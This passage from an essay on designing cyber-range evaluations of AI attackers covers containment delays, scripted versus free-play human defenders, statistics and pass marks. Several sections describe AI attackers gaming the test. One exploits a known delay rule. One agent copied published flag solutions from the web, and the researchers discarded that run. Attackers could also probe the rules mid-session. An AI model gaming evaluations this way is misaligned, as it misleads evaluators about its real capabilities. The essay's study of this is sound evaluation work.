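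The noisy attacker beats only the two slowest teams, and the quiet attacker beats six. Now suppose the organisers allow no containment until some minutes after the first alert:

| Enforced delay | Teams the noisy attacker beats | Teams the quiet attacker beats | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Quiet |
| 25 minutes | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Quiet |
| 45 minutes | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Noisy |
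| 150 minutes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Neither |

The 45-minute delay doesn't affect the quiet attacker, because no team was ready to contain it before then, but it lets the noisy attacker reach the database unhindered.

With no delay, the quiet attacker leads by four teams in ten. With a 45-minute delay, the noisy attacker leads by the same margin, and the variance of the paired difference is still 0.24. The square-root rule for judging limits compares how much of the difference and the variance a limit keeps, and it assumes that the difference keeps its direction. A tester who ran only the 45-minute version couldn't tell from these statistics that the direction had reversed.

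Rice and colleagues found a case in which a timing rule changed which of two strategies did better, although both were defenders' strategies. They added a supervising program that ordered KEEP's agents to repair infected machines. One version gave its orders in a burst, and the other left at least 32 steps between them. The simulator silently discards any order to an agent that is still busy with its last one, so most of the orders in the burst were never carried out. The burst scored −874 and the spaced orders −680. When the researchers held each order until the agent was free, the burst scored −328 and beat the spaced version by 163 points.

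The challenge's documentation included the rule about busy agents, but the simulator gave no error when somebody broke it. The simulator also deducted a point for every discarded repair, a penalty that the published reward tables didn't list. The organisers of a cyber range could easily create a similar problem, for example if their software dropped a containment order during an enforced delay instead of holding it.

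In the Swedish study, the type of defender may also have changed how the attackers ranked. Exploratory did more damage than Guided against the hand-written program and both trained programs, but Guided did more against people. Only five people took part, so this could easily be chance. The study also had no group defending freely, so we can't tell from it whether the two-command limit affected the ranking.

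Supporters of limits can object that free play does not automatically give the right ranking. If most organisations take 45 minutes to approve a containment, the noisy attacker really is more dangerous to them. That justifies warning those organisations, but it supports a general claim that one model is more dangerous than another only if the ranking also holds under several delays or under free play.

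### Attackers that know the rules

A limit can also change what the attacker does. Suppose 85 of the quiet attacker's 120 minutes are pauses to avoid notice. If it knows that nobody can contain it for 45 minutes, it can skip the pauses, reach the database in 35 minutes and beat all ten teams. Its skill hasn't improved, and this approach would fail against a real company. The noisy attacker gains nothing from knowing the rule because it wasn't hiding anyway.

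The attackers in most existing experiments couldn't have done this. The attacker in BlueSTAR, for instance, followed prepared sequences whatever the defenders did. AI models are more resourceful. In one run in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an agent attacking a commercial training network appeared to have captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had looked up published solutions on the web. The researchers threw out that run and could verify only 14 flags as captured without such help. An agent that searches for solutions could also find the length of the delay in a published rulebook.

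Blocking web access would help, but the attacker might still work out the rule during a session. For example, it could set off an alert on a machine it doesn't need and watch how long the machine stays connected. A developer could also tune next year's attacker to this year's rules. No experiment appears to have measured how much AI attackers gain from knowing their opponents' limits, so this premise is based only on reasoning about what they could do.

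#### Hidden and randomised limits

The easiest remedy is to keep the limit secret. A hidden delay is as repeatable as a published one because it is still the same in every session. But secrecy conflicts with the need to show that nobody chose the delay to favour a particular attacker. The organisers can solve this before the first session by giving the rules to an outside body or publishing a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that commits the organisers to a text without revealing it. They can publish the rules after the last session, but any later series of tests would need new ones.

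Randomising the limit gives protection even if the attacker knows the possible limits. Suppose each session is equally likely to have no delay or a 45-minute delay. If the quiet attacker rushes, it beats two teams in ten when there is no delay and all ten when there is, assuming that teams respond to it as they would to the noisy one. On average it beats six teams in ten, the same as if it had stayed quiet.

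Varying the delay at random raises the variance of the paired difference between the noisy and quiet attackers from 0.24, with a fixed delay of either length, to 0.40. A test would therefore need two thirds more teams to measure the difference equally well.

Randomising the delay also doesn't settle which attacker is ahead, because their averages depend on how often the organisers use each delay. In this example both attackers average six teams in ten, but the noisy one would lead if the organisers used the long delay in 60% of sessions, and the quiet one would lead if they used it in 40%. The organisers should use each delay equally often against each attacker and report the results for each delay separately. This removes the extra variation but halves the number of sessions behind each figure.

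### Paying for enough sessions

Skilled people are sometimes available for large experiments. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed a controlled experiment in which over 130 professional red teamers carried out a penetration test, a simulated attack to find weaknesses. The red teamers were attackers, but someone testing AI attackers needs a similar number of defenders.

Amateurs are much cheaper than professionals. Prebot and colleagues paid their 120 players an average of about $8.50 each for 47 minutes, or roughly $1,000 in all. Only 12 of the players had both more than five years' experience in network operations or security and at least a master's degree in a related field. In a test with 104 eight-hour sessions, three professional analysts per session at $100 an hour each would cost about $250,000. The attacker would add only about $17,500 if each session cost $168, as GPT-6.2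 Astra's median run on Zero Energy did.

Whether that allows enough sessions depends on how much the attackers differ. CyberArena, a contest in which AI agents attack each other's services while defending their own, gives some idea of the range. According to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, three models had all solved the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending. In the third round of matches on those challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol captured 52% of its targets, Claude Opus 4.8 37% and GLM-5.3 35%.

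Opposition therefore revealed differences that did not show up in the undefended challenges. By the earlier sample-size formula, and assuming independent attempts, a tester would need about 170 attempts per model to detect a gap between 52% and 37%, and about 9,000 to detect one between 37% and 35%. The organisers played 466 valid matches among 12 combinations of model and software, and still couldn't separate the top two statistically.

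CyberArena could run that many matches because its defenders were AI agents and each match took an hour. With human defenders, testers can probably run enough matches to detect large differences but not small ones. Limits would change this only if they reduced the variation in results much more than they reduced the difference being measured.

### Two rival views

#### Scripts plus a few free sessions

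Some testers would use scripted defenders to rank the attackers, then hold a few sessions with unrestricted human defenders to look for anything the script had missed. A script costs little to run hundreds of times and applies the same rules to every attacker. These testers prefer this approach to bounded free play, which could be too noisy for a ranking and too restricted for a realistic test.

Exercise organisers already standardise one side when they want to assess the other. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an exercise with 40 participants in which a professional red team followed a prepared scenario so that every defending team would have an equal load. Testers can't script the AI attackers they are assessing, but they could script the defenders so that each attacker faces the same defence.

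A few free sessions can't confirm the scripted ranking unless the attackers' success rates are far apart. Suppose one attacker's true success rate in free sessions is 60% and another's is 20%. With five sessions each, the better one will come out ahead 86% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, it will come out ahead only half the time, and otherwise the two will tie or the worse one will lead. Supporters can reply that they want the free sessions for discovery, and one session in which an analyst stops the intruder in a way the script doesn't cover does show that the script is incomplete. But it doesn't show whether the gap changes the ranking.

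#### Free play only

Others would say that we can learn about real defence only from free play, because real analysts don't wait for a referee's timer and whoever designs the limits can't know in advance which response would have mattered. A ranking made under artificial rules may hold only where those rules apply.

Paul Van Riper's complaint about Millennium Challenge is the best-known statement of this view. Slate reported that he wrote that, instead of a free-play game between two sides, "it simply became a scripted exercise". War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* adds that each time the organisers restored the blue fleet, they took away more of the red team's capabilities, until the blue team could compete.

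The organisers imposed those restrictions on the attacker and added them as they went along. Bounded free play restricts the defenders, by rules that don't depend on who is winning, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Real analysts also work under limits, such as shifts, missing tools and managers who won't let them disconnect the file server. A range where defenders may do anything could be less realistic than one that copies those limits.

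The strongest argument for free play is that nobody can know whether limits distort a result without comparing it with results from free sessions. That is a reason to run free play at least once on a large scale, but not to require it in every later test.

The disagreement is partly about facts. If scripted defenders rank attackers in the same order as free ones, scripts are good enough for ranking. If limited defenders match that order but scripted ones don't, the compromise of limiting human defenders is justified. If neither matches it, ranking attackers requires free play.

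### The missing experiment

The Swedish study comes closest to testing the same attackers against scripted, limited and free human defenders. It ran two attack settings against no defence, three defensive programs, and a few people with limited powers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared several kinds of AI defence but used only one attacking model in those sessions, so there is no ranking of attackers to check.

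The experiment needs at least two attackers, and four would be better. With only two, a coin toss would give the same ranking as free play half the time. Each attacker also has to be good enough to give the defenders something to do, because attackers that never get past the first machine will score about the same against every kind of defence. In a September 2026 trial, only 33 of 310 AI agents completed the full training attack, according to Antipov.

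The attackers should differ in speed and stealth, since limits seem most likely to distort those differences. Their developers should fix each model's version and instructions before the first session, and every session should start with a fresh copy.

There would be three groups of defenders, or arms:

- In the scripted arm, a program follows the best branching script that experienced analysts can write beforehand.
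- In the bounded arm, teams choose freely within a short delay, a common set of tools, staged permissions and a schedule of routine injects.
- In the free arm, teams may do anything the general rules allow, on the same network and with as many people.

The organisers would group teams by experience, then randomly assign the teams in each group to the bounded or free arm. Each team would stay in one arm, because a team that had played freely would bring what it had learned into the limited sessions. Each team would face every attacker, in a random order and on matched but different networks. On each day of testing, the organisers would also do undefended runs to check that the attackers still worked.

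#### Pass marks

The organisers should decide what counts as success before they see any results. These pass marks are only suggestions:

| Measure | Calculation | Pass mark for the bounded arm |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Variance of the difference between two attackers' scores | At most half that of free play |
| Attacker difference | Average gap between two attackers' scores | At least 75% of the gap under free play |
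| Ranking agreement | Pairs of attackers in the same order as under free play | At least 5 of the 6 pairs |
| Response to probes | Information that a team's first action gives about the attack | At least two thirds of that under free play |

The scores for noise and attacker difference should be judged together, because a limit that halves the variance is worthwhile only if it keeps at least 71% of the gap between attackers. Reviewers should also count useful actions that weren't on the sealed list of expected responses, since a branching script could get full marks on the probe test.

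The scripted arm should face the same test of ranking agreement. Neither arm should be expected to agree perfectly, since even two statistical methods applied to the same CyberArena matches gave rankings that disagreed on about 5 of the 66 pairs (a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.85). But a random ranking of four attackers would have a one-in-six chance of reaching the mark of five matching pairs out of six, so passing on ranking alone would be weak evidence.

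Setting rules in advance is practical even after a project has started. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from several random starting points and had to choose which versions to continue training. Before reading most of the scores, they decided to take the versions in numerical order until the computing time ran out.

### What twelve results per arm can show

Twelve teams per arm sounds like a large experiment, and for measuring noise it is far too small. To compare the noise in two arms, the tester divides one variance by the other. If the scores are normally distributed and each arm has 12 independent sessions, the 95% interval for the true ratio is:

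*0.29 × estimated ratio to 3.5 × estimated ratio*

Suppose the variance in the bounded arm is half that in the free arm, so the estimated ratio is 0.5. The interval then runs from about 0.14 to 1.7, so the limits might have removed 86% of the variance or increased it by 70%. The result would meet the pass mark but provide almost no evidence that the limits worked.

If the tester is measuring the difference between two attackers, each independent result requires a new team and two sessions. The tester would need about 35 teams per arm for an estimated variance ratio of 0.5 to have an interval entirely below 1, and about 67 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the variance.

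The attacker difference would be just as uncertain. With the invented variance of 650 used earlier, if 12 free-play teams showed a 10-point lead for attacker A, the interval would run from −6 to 26. The tester couldn't tell whether A was ahead, let alone whether the limits had preserved 75% of its lead.

Real scores are also unlikely to be normally distributed. In the CAGE audit, KEEP's scores in a typical scenario had a standard deviation of 36.5 points across repeated runs, but in the most variable scenario it was 335. Leaving out just five of the 100 scenarios reduced the share of variance due to KEEP's random choices from 88.9% to 72.0%. One disastrous session could similarly account for most of the variance in an arm with 12 teams.

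Results from only a few runs can also look too consistent. Rice and colleagues ran another trained defender, H-MARL, four times on the 100 scenarios, and its average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.97 points. After two more runs, the standard deviation was 2.76 points, almost three times as large.

### Pooling results and running the test in stages

If each of 12 teams faces four attackers instead of two, the tester can pool the unexplained variation from all 48 sessions in an arm. The interval then narrows to between 0.5 and 2 times the estimated ratio, about as precise as with 34 teams facing two attackers each. This assumes that the unexplained variation is similar for every attacker, which may be false if teams agree on how to respond to a loud attack but disagree about a quiet one. It also assumes that teams don't tire or drop out over the four sessions.

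CyberArena shows how to build a comparison gradually. The organisers began with 48 calibration matches, then ran more matches in batches of 24. After each batch, they updated a statistical model that pooled the results and gave separate estimates of each agent's ability to attack, defend and keep its services running. They chose the matches they expected to be most informative. A test with people could use a similar model, although it would be harder to call in a particular team at short notice.

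A tester with a limited budget could run the missing experiment in three stages. The first stage would use AI agents as defenders in all three arms. Hundreds of cheap sessions could expose broken tools, loopholes in the limits and delays that let every attacker win, though the results wouldn't predict how people would do. The second stage would be a pilot with perhaps six human teams per arm, which is enough to notice if a limit makes nearly every team do the same thing at every probe, but too few to measure noise. The third stage would be the main experiment, with its size based on the pilot's variances.

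The pass marks should stay the same throughout, and the organisers should decide beforehand whether the pilot results will count in the final analysis. Aref and colleagues combined a pilot of 10 people per condition with a main group of 30, which is reasonable if nothing changes in between. But if the organisers try four sets of limits in the pilot and keep the one with the least noise, its low noise was probably partly due to luck. Including its pilot results would make it look better than it is.

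### Finding the limit that matters

If the bounded arm fails, the organisers need to know which limit caused the failure. They can start with the full set of limits and remove one at a time, giving each reduced set to a new group of teams. Testing each limit alone can miss harm that two limits do together.

Two limits can change the result much more together than either does alone. For example, the noisy attacker needs 30 minutes to reach the payroll database and beats two teams in ten under free play. A 25-minute delay alone doesn't change that. If the organisers instead require a referee's approval, which takes ten minutes, every team acts ten minutes later than it would have, and the attacker beats three. If they impose both limits and teams can't ask for approval until the delay ends, nobody can act before minute 35, and the attacker beats all ten.

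Removing either limit from the full set brings the number back down to two or three, so the organisers would learn that the two limits together caused the problem. They could then let teams ask for approval during the delay, which would keep both limits and allow the faster teams to act at minute 25.

Removing limits one at a time can miss the effect of limits that overlap. If a 45-minute delay and a permission that opens at minute 45 are both in force, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks every team until then. When no single removal helps, the organisers should try removing limits in pairs, starting with those that restrict the same action.
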